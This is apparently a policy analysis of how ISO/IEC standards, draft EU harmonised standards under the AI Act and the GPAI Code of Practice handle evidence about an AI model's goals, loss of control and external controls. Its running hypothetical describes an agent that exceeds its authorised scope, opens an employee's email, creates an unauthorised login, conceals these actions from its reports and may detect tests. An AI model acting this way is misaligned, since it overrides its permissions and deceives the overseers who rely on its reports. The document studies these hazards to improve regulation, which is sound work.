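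There is also no rule for judging an agent's goals from its output. According to ISO/IEC, a test of stability relies on existing knowledge of the expected output. For a photograph of a car, the expected output is "car". For an agent, deleting a file may be what the user wanted or a serious violation, and the same deletion can fit several different goals. Consistent output does not show that a goal is safe either, since the model that learned to get complaints marked as resolved could pass a test of stability.

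Safety engineers rarely measure safety directly, but break it down into properties they can specify. ISO/IEC 24029-2 refers to "proxy specifications" for conditions in the environment. A developer could similarly test that an agent never changes files outside its scope, always reports its actions and stops when told to. Each test would provide evidence about one behaviour, but to draw a conclusion about the model's goals, the developer would also need a reason to think that an agent with unsafe goals would fail at least one test. Neither a proof of robustness nor a low failure rate provides that reason.

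### Control and transfer of control

Controllability avoids part of this problem because people can stop a system without knowing why it is misbehaving. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) recommends controllability for systems whose behaviour developers cannot fully explain or verify. Controllability is also a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which SC 42 covers in separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105.

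TS 8200 uses a definition of control from engineering. Controlling a system means comparing its output with the expected output and correcting it when the two differ. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, which can be software. It acts through control points, such as a switch or a function that accepts commands.

Transfer of control means handing control points from one controller to another. Suppose a monitoring program supervises the hypothetical agent and detects an unusual action. The program releases the control points to an engineer. The transfer does not change what the agent is doing, but the engineer can now pause it or remove its access to an account. ISO/IEC wants developers to consider how long such a transfer takes, what it costs and what could be uncertain on either side during the transfer.

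Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to the controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The first condition would cause trouble for the hypothetical developer. If the engineer sees only the agent's reports, the engineer can't see the 4 violations or correct them. However, TS 8200 also allows a controller to request internal values or watch what the system physically does, and it treats the AI and the mechanism that controls it as two separate systems. A developer could therefore record file changes on a server that the agent cannot edit, so that the engineer would not have to trust the agent's account.

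The definitions in TS 8200 are usefully cautious. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and uncertain states count as unsafe. TS 8200 also notes that a system can operate as specified while in an unsafe state. The agent did this in the 4 runs if its specification covered only the assigned task. ISO/IEC concedes that developers cannot list every state of a deep learning system in advance, because they cannot fully determine its possible outputs.

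TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as one in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. Possible causes include a communication failure, a shortage of resources, a security problem and "system defection", which presumably means a defect. The definition describes a system that is unable to respond, though an engineer might argue that it also covers an agent that receives a stop command and works around it. The definitions, overview and clause titles do not mention a system that resists control or conceals what it is doing.

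The specification has clauses on controllability requirements, levels of controllability, and verification and validation. Its testing section covers functional tests, such as whether a control works, and non-functional tests, which generally concern qualities such as speed. It also recommends testing whether the system can reach its intended states. A developer of the hypothetical agent might issue a stop command during 200 different tasks and check each time that the agent stopped. By the earlier calculation, 200 successes would put the failure rate below about 1.5 per cent under the tested conditions.

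This test would be much more informative if the developer designed it for an agent that might resist. The developer could issue the stop command just before the agent finished a task, when stopping would make it lose its reward. The developer could also give the agent a way to disable the command and check whether the agent used it. Nothing in the scope or overview of TS 8200 prevents such tests, and an organisation could write them into its own requirements. But another developer could test only that the stop button works when the agent has no reason to avoid it.

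### Answers to the five questions

1. **Does the group cover the model itself?** Yes, in part. The robustness methods apply directly to a neural network, and the testing overview covers components as well as systems. TS 8200 deals with systems.
2. **Does it name unsafe goals as a hazard?** The 2024 outline on generative AI does, and it describes a model that deceives its supervisors. That project is still a draft.
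3. **Does it prescribe a method of evidence?** It does for robustness, and TS 8200 includes testing for controllability. The outline on generative AI names deceptive behaviour but gives no method for detecting it.
4. **Does it set a level that results must meet?** The robustness standard leaves the developer to specify the acceptable variation, and the quality guidance deliberately gives no thresholds.
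5. **Does it require an outside check?** ISO and IEC's neutrality principle keeps such a demand out of product standards. SC 42 is dealing with conformity assessment in separate projects, ISO/IEC 42107 and ISO/IEC 26582, which a later section covers.

These methods can still support a strong argument for safety when a developer relies on external controls instead of trusting the model. A developer might formally verify a small network that blocks dangerous commands, estimate how often the agent triggers it, and test that an engineer can take over in time. Each result would be useful even if the agent's goals were unknown. The argument would be strongest for an agent confined to a few machines, where the developer can specify what it may do and observe whether it does anything else.

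## European harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems

European harmonised standards are voluntary, as are ISO/IEC standards on AI, but following a harmonised standard can give a company a legal advantage under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the three recognised European standards organisations, write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

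The AI Act's harmonised standards cover high-risk AI systems, which have to meet product requirements because of how they are used. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds a hiring product on another developer's general-purpose model is the provider of that product. The model's developer has separate duties, which a code of practice supports.

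### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The Act sets the results a high-risk system must achieve, and standards supply the technical detail. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. None of these articles is about a model's goals, though a system that pursued the wrong goals could breach several of them.

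According to the Council of the EU, the Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission adopted a new request, C(2025) 3871, with a later deadline. In the request's recitals, it ties the standards' legal effect to high-risk AI systems and Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission lists the ten areas in the table below and confirms that current work focuses on high-risk systems. In the standards' numbers, "prEN" marks a draft and "EN" a published standard.

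| Area requested | Main standard | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In preparation, October 2025 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229 | In preparation; part number changed in 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229 | In preparation; part number changed in 2026 |
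| Accuracy | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation, October 2025 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation, October 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; reported as cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Separate framework | In preparation, October 2025 |

After JTC 21 drafts a standard, CEN and CENELEC send it to the national standards bodies for a public enquiry, in which they vote and comment. The committee revises the text, the national bodies normally vote again, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result. The Commission then reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness in this process.

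Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity.

The presumption of conformity makes omissions in a standard more important. If the Commission cites a risk management standard that does not require providers to consider a model's goals, a provider could follow it, produce no evidence about goals, and still be presumed to manage risk adequately. An authority could challenge the provider but would have to show that the system breaches the Act, whereas under a voluntary standard with no legal effect, the provider would have to show that it complies.

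A provider can also comply without a harmonised standard, by using the Commission's common specifications, other standards, or its own technical solution. According to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a provider that uses another standard or its own solution has to justify its choice and provide objective evidence that it meets each requirement. A provider with a strong argument about its model's goals could therefore submit it, but this would take more work than following the harmonised standards.

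### When the high-risk rules apply

The rules for uses such as hiring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The standards were late, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025) reported that the Commission had proposed to apply the rules only once standards and other support tools were available. The EU's legislators instead chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

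Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is a safety component of a product under the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. Medical devices, toys and lifts are examples.

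Further delays to the standards will not change these dates. If the Commission has not cited a risk management standard by December 2027, providers of hiring systems will have to show in some other way that their risk management complies. A system that reaches the market before the date that applies to it falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches a hiring product in 2027 and replaces the underlying model in 2028 would have to decide whether the replacement is a significant change.

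### EN 18286: quality management

EN 18286 is the first of these standards to be finished. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to enquiry in October 2025, where it failed and drew 1,288 comments. They adopted the standard in July 2026. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

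The clauses described here come from the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The published standard is for sale, but the free sample in the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286* (2026) is still that draft. The committee may have changed any of these clauses after the enquiry failed and drew many comments.

In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ISO 9001 it also includes what customers expect. The Commission asked for a new standard instead of using ISO/IEC 42001 because of this narrower purpose. The provider decides which AI systems its quality management system covers and states the intended purpose of each, meaning the use it offers the system for. It then turns the legal requirements into explicit features of each AI system. These features must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with each other, and possible to verify or validate.

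Clause 8.4 requires the provider to test the system against its specifications. The test plans must suit the intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse the provider has identified. They must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must be reproducible, so the plans must set out the test conditions. The provider must also validate that the system suits its intended purpose before release, and again after modifications, even minor ones.

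These requirements are stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation exclude its testing control if it can justify doing so. A provider that followed the draft could not test an agent informally and decide afterwards that the results looked good. But the provider still chooses what to measure and sets the limit, as under ISO/IEC 42001, so the original model with its 2 per cent rate could pass.

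In ISO/IEC 42001, a requirement can be "generally implied", so an auditor could argue that everyone expects an agent to respect its limits. CEN-CENELEC made a small change to the definition in the draft, removing those words and leaving only needs and expectations that are stated and obligatory. This matters for the 4 runs in which the hypothetical agent left its scope and did not report it, because an auditor would have to find a written requirement that the agent breached. The provider's specification might contain one. If it doesn't, the auditor could turn to the Act's human oversight requirement and argue that nobody can oversee an agent that leaves actions out of its reports.

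Other clauses could help the provider find a problem later. The provider must review planned and unintended changes to a system, monitor it after release, and act on new risks. Monitoring must consider interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The provider must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if somebody dies or the incident involves critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. If an agent exceeded its permissions without any such result, the provider would not have to report it.

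The clause on suppliers matters most for products built on another company's model. The provider must set criteria for choosing suppliers, keep supplied components within the control of its quality management system, and decide what checks those components need. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that the provider tell suppliers what it requires of them. A careful provider could refuse to buy a model unless the developer disclosed every failed test, but a small software company may have little chance of getting a frontier developer to agree. The draft does not specify any particular test of a supplied model.

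The draft does not require an outside assessment. The provider must write its documentation for auditors and keep it available to authorities and notified bodies, the independent assessors that governments designate. But under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a hiring system assesses its own conformity without a notified body.

EN 18286 also gives only a narrow presumption of conformity. An annex to the draft matches the standard's clauses mainly to Article 17, and to parts of Article 11 on documentation and Article 72 on monitoring. For risk management, the match holds only if the provider also uses a system that complies with Article 9. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore still has to show by other means that its product manages risk adequately and is accurate, robust and secure.

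### prEN 18228: risk management

Unsafe goals would most naturally appear as a hazard in the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to enquiry in May 2026. The draft follows a product-safety approach, so it covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it leaves out risks to the organisation itself.

The two European drafts share a set of linked concepts. Harm is injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In product safety generally, a hazardous situation is one in which a hazard exposes people to possible harm. A risk scenario presumably describes how that situation comes about. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

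In a hiring product, the hazard might be a model that gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment. The scenario is that a recruiter uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The hazardous situation is that a parent returning to work applies, and the harm is that the parent loses a fair chance at the job. The provider would estimate how often the harm would occur and how serious it would be.

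The contents list of prEN 18228 gives the order of the work:

1. Set criteria for acceptable risk, both for each remaining risk and for all of them together.
2. Define the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and identify the system's characteristics related to risk.
3. Identify hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations.
4. Estimate the risks and evaluate them.
5. Test the system, which can include testing in real-world conditions.
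6. Control the risks in a set order of preference.
7. Evaluate each residual risk (the risk that remains after control), then the overall residual risk.
8. Collect and review information before and after release.

Whether a provider considers a model's goals at all depends on the third step. On a plain reading of the definitions, a model that pursues an unintended goal is a potential source of harm and therefore a hazard. A provider that knew about the 4 runs could hardly leave this hazard out. But a provider that had never considered the possibility could complete every step without addressing it.

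Annex A could help such a provider, because it contains about five pages of example hazards with related scenarios and harms. The public sample of the draft ends before the annex, so it does not show whether the examples include loss of control or deception. The annex is informative (non-binding), so its examples could prompt a provider to think about goals but could not require it to.

The draft also lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. According to its scope, it requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". There is good reason for this, since no single number could suit both a hiring tool and a system that controls a power station. The provider still has less freedom than under ISO/IEC 42001, because the draft has separate clauses on the policy and process for setting the criteria, and an annex on the objective evidence behind them. A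 provider that accepted a 2 per cent rate of hidden violations would presumably have to explain why, but the explanation could be limited to the harm those violations were likely to cause in its own product.

Testing in real-world conditions may be the most useful part for alignment. CEN-CENELEC defines it as temporary testing for the intended purpose, in the intended setting, outside a laboratory or simulation. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a real setting such as a recruitment office would give it fewer signs of one, though unusual monitoring might still reveal the test. The results also wouldn't show how the model behaves in other settings.

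### Trustworthiness, cybersecurity and data

The prEN 18229 drafts cover the Act's requirements on record-keeping (logging), transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In October 2025 the committee planned to put the first three in Part 1 and the last two in Part 2. By July 2026, the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gave its title as only "Logging", so the committee has presumably moved transparency and oversight to other parts. prEN 18228 refers to Part 1 by its older, longer title, so anyone citing these drafts needs to check their dates.

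For the hypothetical agent, logging could matter more than accuracy or robustness, because a provider needs a record other than the agent's own reports. In a hiring product, the provider could detect that the agent had left its scope from a log of every file it opened, but not from a log of only the final rankings. A related standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will specify how to log events while an AI system operates. Whether such logs can expose a violation will depend on which events are recorded.

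Transparency and human oversight also depend on such records. A good oversight standard could require that the recruiter in charge have a source of information besides the agent's summary.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity. Measures against attackers can also restrict an agent with an unintended goal, because strict permission limits work no matter who or what tries to exceed them. But security tests usually simulate an attack. A hiring agent could resist every malicious instruction hidden in a CV and still act outside its scope when nobody is attacking it.

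The drafts on datasets and bias, prEN 18284 and prEN 18283, cover issues related to one way a model can acquire the wrong goal. Suppose a provider wants to find people who will do a job well, so it trains a model on past hiring decisions. The model instead learns to find people whom past recruiters would have hired. Comparing the model's scores for men and women could reveal the difference between these goals if the recruiters favoured men, but might not if they favoured people who interviewed confidently, even though the model would be just as wrong.

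### The hypothetical model in a hiring product

A second company builds a hiring agent on the retrained model. The agent reads applications, ranks them against an employer's criteria and books interviews. It is authorised to access only a folder of applications and a calendar. The company is the provider, and it plans to follow the European standards, assuming that the final versions resemble the drafts.

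The product is high-risk because its intended purpose is recruitment. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make intended purpose the key criterion, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). A provider that intends a system for many uses has to describe all of them so that the high-risk ones are visible. A separate Mondaq summary adds that a human recruiter's involvement does not change the classification, and a provider cannot avoid that classification by splitting one product into several linked agents.

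The provider begins its risk assessment by asking what could harm applicants. It lists biased rankings, leaks of personal data, qualified people the system rejects by mistake, and recruiters who trust the rankings too much. This starting point affects what the provider notices, as two hypothetical violations show.

In the first case, the agent opens the email account of a current employee who once worked with an applicant, finds a complaint about the applicant, and lowers the applicant's ranking. The agent does not mention the email in its explanation. This interferes with the applicant's privacy and chance of fair treatment, so the provider has good reason to record a hazard, which it could call "use of unauthorised data".

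In the second, the agent creates an extra login for itself on the company's server to finish a slow task overnight. It leaves this out of its report too. The rankings are accurate and no applicant is harmed, so a provider that looks for harm to applicants has little reason to record this as a hazard, although a security reviewer might object to the login. An alignment researcher could find this violation more worrying than the first, because an agent that obtains access nobody gave it may do the same in products where it can cause much more damage.

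The provider can deal with the first violation without finding out why it happened. In product safety, the usual order is to remove a hazard through design, then add protective measures, and then give warnings. Here the provider blocks the agent's access to email, then tests the product on 200 recruitment tasks and finds no unauthorised use of data. If the provider's limit was 1 violation in 200 runs, the product passes. By the calculation in the previous section, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. With one run per applicant, that would affect up to 750 of 50,000 applicants.

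The provider might never learn about the developer's original 4 runs, since it did not train the model and the runs may have involved software or financial records unrelated to recruitment. If it did learn about them, the provider could answer that its own agent can reach only applications and a calendar. That answer would be sound for its own product, but the developer could also sell the same model to a company whose agent has access to every file on a server.

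That other product might not be subject to any of these standards. If its intended purpose is to organise files, and this is not a use listed in Annex III and does not make it a safety component of a regulated product, it is not high-risk. The file-organising agent would have more access and more opportunity to pursue an unintended goal than the hiring agent, but its provider would have fewer duties. Classification by use works well when the danger comes from the decision a system helps to make, but less well when it comes from the model and what it can access.

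Assessing a system against its intended purpose has an important advantage, because "rank applications for office jobs" comes much closer to defining a population of test tasks than "have safe goals" does. The provider can collect real applications, decide in advance what counts as a violation, and test the product in the offices that will use it. The results may be good evidence that the product is safe enough for recruitment, but they are weak evidence about the model's goals, because the provider has deliberately excluded most situations in which different goals would lead to different actions.

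### Could the drafts still require alignment tests?

A defender of the European approach could reply that the drafts already require a provider to consider more than normal use. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228 adds that misuse can be unintentional. The hiring provider might therefore have to consider a recruiter who tells the agent to find out everything it can about an applicant, or an applicant's AI agent that tries to negotiate a better ranking.

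These cases would produce some useful tests. For example, the recruiter's instruction gives the agent a reason to exceed its scope, and the provider could check whether the agent does so and whether it reports having done so. But the definition of misuse covers what people do with a system and how it interacts with other systems. In the 4 runs, the users gave the agent ordinary tasks and it exceeded its scope on its own, which is hard to describe as misuse. The provider would need to treat the behaviour as a hazard of normal use, which the broad definition of a hazard allows.

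The other possible route is the state of the art, meaning the generally accepted level of technical practice at a given time. Under prEN 18228, a provider takes this into account when it decides whether a system is suitable for the market. The draft of EN 18286 similarly requires tests to follow best practices and makes senior managers responsible for ensuring that someone monitors the state of the art where necessary. If most competent developers began to test agents for hidden violations, a provider that did not would find it harder to call its risk management adequate, even without an amendment to the standard.

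This is the stronger argument, but a note in prEN 18228 limits it. The note describes the state of the art as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. Comparing an agent's report with the server's logs would probably qualify already, since it requires no new science and would be familiar to any company that takes audits seriously. Attempts to read a model's aims from its internal workings are still much closer to research. The clause could therefore require evidence that an agent stays within its scope, but not evidence of whether retraining changed its aim or only taught it to avoid certain violations.

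An authority that wants alignment tests would also have to show that they are generally accepted practice. If the Commission cites prEN 18228, the authority will have to overcome the presumption of conformity, which will take more than the opinion of a few researchers. A published standard that describes the hazard would help. SC 42's draft guidance on generative AI could become one, because its outline describes models that learn to act differently under supervision. If that description stays in the final text, an authority could cite it as evidence that a competent provider should have considered this hazard.

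## EU rules for general-purpose models: a code of practice

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever products companies build on them. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, which the Commission says include loss of control.

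The Act calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

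### No harmonised standard yet

Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, allows harmonised standards for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, with the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but standards for the duties on general-purpose models only "as applicable". That wording seems to leave the Commission some freedom over when to request the latter, and perhaps whether to do so.

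The European Commission does not appear to have requested standards for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported on 10 November 2025 that the Commission was holding back these standards to test a code of practice first. He wrote that companies could therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

JTC 21 does not appear to have started such a standard on its own initiative either. In October 2025 its parent bodies, CEN and CENELEC, agreed to speed up its work and to have a small group finish the six most delayed drafts. But their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) ties these measures to the Commission's existing requests, which concern high-risk systems.

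There is a reasonable case for waiting. Most of the high-risk standards were still drafts three years after the Commission first requested them. If a test method for frontier models took as long to write, it could be out of date by the time it was published.

### Who wrote the Code, and its legal effect

For now, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills the gap. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and it is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

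Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over nine months, with several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts. The chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the full text. They also warn that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

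Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to *AI Act*, a summary by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

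Signatories of the Code do not seem to benefit from a "presumption of compliance", although UGGC Avocats writes that they should. The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, therefore has no presumption to overcome when it doubts that a signatory complies.

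### Identifying loss of control as a risk

The chapter requires each signatory to write a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Before releasing a model, the signatory must also identify and analyse these risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce any that are not. The chapter uses "will" for these commitments where a standard would use "shall".

A signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition covers a model that receives a stop command and works around it, whereas ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines an out of control state in terms of a system that cannot respond.

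The definition also lists possible causes, which include several terms from alignment research. The same terms recur elsewhere in the chapter:

| Term | Cause of loss of control | Other places in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Yes | List of propensities |
| Deception | Yes | Lists of capabilities and propensities; glossary; rules on evaluation |
| Resistance to goal modification | Yes | List of propensities, if harmful |
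| Power-seeking | Yes | List of propensities |
| Evading human oversight | Not listed separately | List of capabilities; definition of deception |

The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Its example is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately performs badly. The list of propensities also includes collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have.

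These lists make the hazard much harder to overlook than under ISO/IEC 42001 or the European draft on risk management. But the chapter treats the propensities only as potential sources of risk, and a signatory does not have to test for each one separately. The signatory also chooses how many risk scenarios to write and how detailed they should be.

### Evaluating the model

Signatories must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". (Affordances are what a model's circumstances allow it to do, such as the tools it can use.) For loss of control, the "and/or" probably does not permit a developer to test capabilities alone. The code requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, and a developer cannot easily analyse a risk that comes from misalignment without looking for misalignment. The wording more plausibly permits testing capabilities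 alone when a model is too weak to escape control whatever its goals are.

The evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This is stricter than the European draft on risk management, where generally accepted practice is enough. Under the Code, a developer can't dismiss a promising method of detecting hidden goals just because most of the industry has not adopted it.

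The chapter also sets conditions on the quality of the tests:

- **Internal validity.** The results must be accurate for the setting tested. A developer can show this with large enough samples, for example, or by keeping test data out of training.
- **External validity.** The results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can document how the test differs from real use.
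- **Reproducibility.** Other researchers must be able to obtain consistent results under the same conditions.
- **Elicitation.** The developer must try to bring out the model's full abilities and tendencies, and minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers.
- **Open-ended testing.** Part of the work must look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking a fixed list.

Evaluators should also have enough access to do this, including, where appropriate, access to the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and the version with the fewest safety measures. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

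The chapter calls for more evidence about a general-purpose model than any other European or ISO/IEC document described so far, but it does not specify a test for misalignment. It gives examples of methods, such as red teaming, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a problem so that they can study it. Two developers could choose different methods and both claim to be at the forefront of research.

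### Deciding what is acceptable

The developer sets the pass level by defining risk tiers, which are levels of risk that trigger particular safety measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The chapter requires developers to define tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities.

For loss of control, a developer might define these three tiers:

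1. The agent can complete tasks that take a person a day, without supervision.
2. The agent can complete tasks that take a person a month.
3. The agent can switch off its own monitoring undetected in more than 10 per cent of attempts.

These tiers satisfy the conditions if the model has not reached the third tier. All three measure what the agent can do when testers push it, and none limits how often it may leave its authorised scope on its own. So the developer could have excellent evidence about the agent's propensities but no rule for acting on it.

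This emphasis on capabilities is defensible for weaker models, because an agent that cannot evade supervision is unlikely to escape human control even if it has a bad goal. Developers also know more about measuring capabilities than about measuring goals. But once a model reaches the highest tier, developers can no longer argue that it is incapable of escaping control, so they have to rely on external controls, the model's propensities, or both. Even then, the chapter does not require a tier for propensities.

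The developer must still justify its criteria and add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its tests missed something or that the model subverts a safety measure. The developer also chooses the size of this margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer cannot proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

### The report to the AI Office

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim version. The report must describe the model's propensities and include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The developer must also include any test runs that "materially inform" the understanding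 of a risk.

Two requirements are especially useful for alignment. First, the developer must supply a model specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. An assessor needs this statement of intended goals to judge whether the model's actual goals differ. But the chapter does not require the developer to measure how closely the model follows its specification.

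Second, the developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A developer might state, for example, that its argument depends on people being able to read the model's written reasoning. If the model later began to reason in a form people could not follow, the developer would have to update the report. Even if the justification still holds, the developer must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

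### External evaluators

Both the developer's own team and external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer, and the developer must attach any available reports from them. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this testing examines the model itself.

A developer can go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no *known* difference in propensities that would materially raise it. A developer that looked carefully for hidden violations and found some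 could therefore have more trouble claiming this second exemption than one that never looked.

After release, developers must also give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and to the versions with the fewest safety measures, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Developers cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

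A separate commitment requires someone to report to the board or a similar body on whether the developer's risk processes are adequate, with outside assurance "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a checklist, but it covers who is responsible for managing risk, not what a model's goals are.

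| Question | Answer for the safety and security chapter | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the model itself? | Yes, including versions with few or no safety measures | How to account for products built on the model |
| Does it name unsafe goals as a hazard? | Yes, as causes of loss of control and as propensities | The risk scenarios |
| Does it prescribe a method of evidence? | In part: it sets conditions on the quality of evaluations | The tests for misalignment |
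| Does it set a level that results must meet? | No | The tiers, the safety margin and any limit on propensities |
| Does it require an outside check? | Yes, with two exceptions | The choice of evaluator |

### The hypothetical release under the Code

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical agent has signed the chapter and its model counts as having systemic risk.

The developer must consider loss of control, and the 4 violations that the agent did not report before retraining are relevant information about the model. The developer could argue that these omissions are not deception because a rate of 2 per cent is not systematic. An evaluator could reply that the agent left out the violation in all 4 runs where there was one to report. The evaluator's argument seems stronger, though we cannot tell from 4 cases why the agent left the violations out.

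The 200 clean runs after retraining would probably not be enough. The sample is small and the tasks may resemble those used in retraining, so the developer would have trouble showing internal or external validity. It should test the model on new tasks and look for signs that the model detects when it is being tested. An outside evaluator should do the same unless an exception applies.

Under the three tiers above, the developer could still pass its own criteria by concluding that the agent has not reached the third, because every known violation showed up in the server's logs. It would then have to explain to the AI Office why an agent that hides unauthorised actions poses an acceptable risk, and when that judgment would no longer hold.

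If the developer drew five random transcripts from the original 200, the chance of including at least one of the 4 violations would be only about 10 per cent. The developer should include those 4 anyway, because they materially inform the understanding of the risk. Even if it objects that they come from a version it never released, it must also describe its safety measures and their limitations. One limitation, given as an example in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, is that training on undesirable behaviour can make later instances of it harder to identify. That is the doubt about the retraining, and the developer could hardly discuss it honestly without mentioning what the retraining was meant to fix.

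The company that builds a hiring product on the model might still not learn about the 4 runs. The developer has to publish only a summary of its report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove commercially sensitive information.

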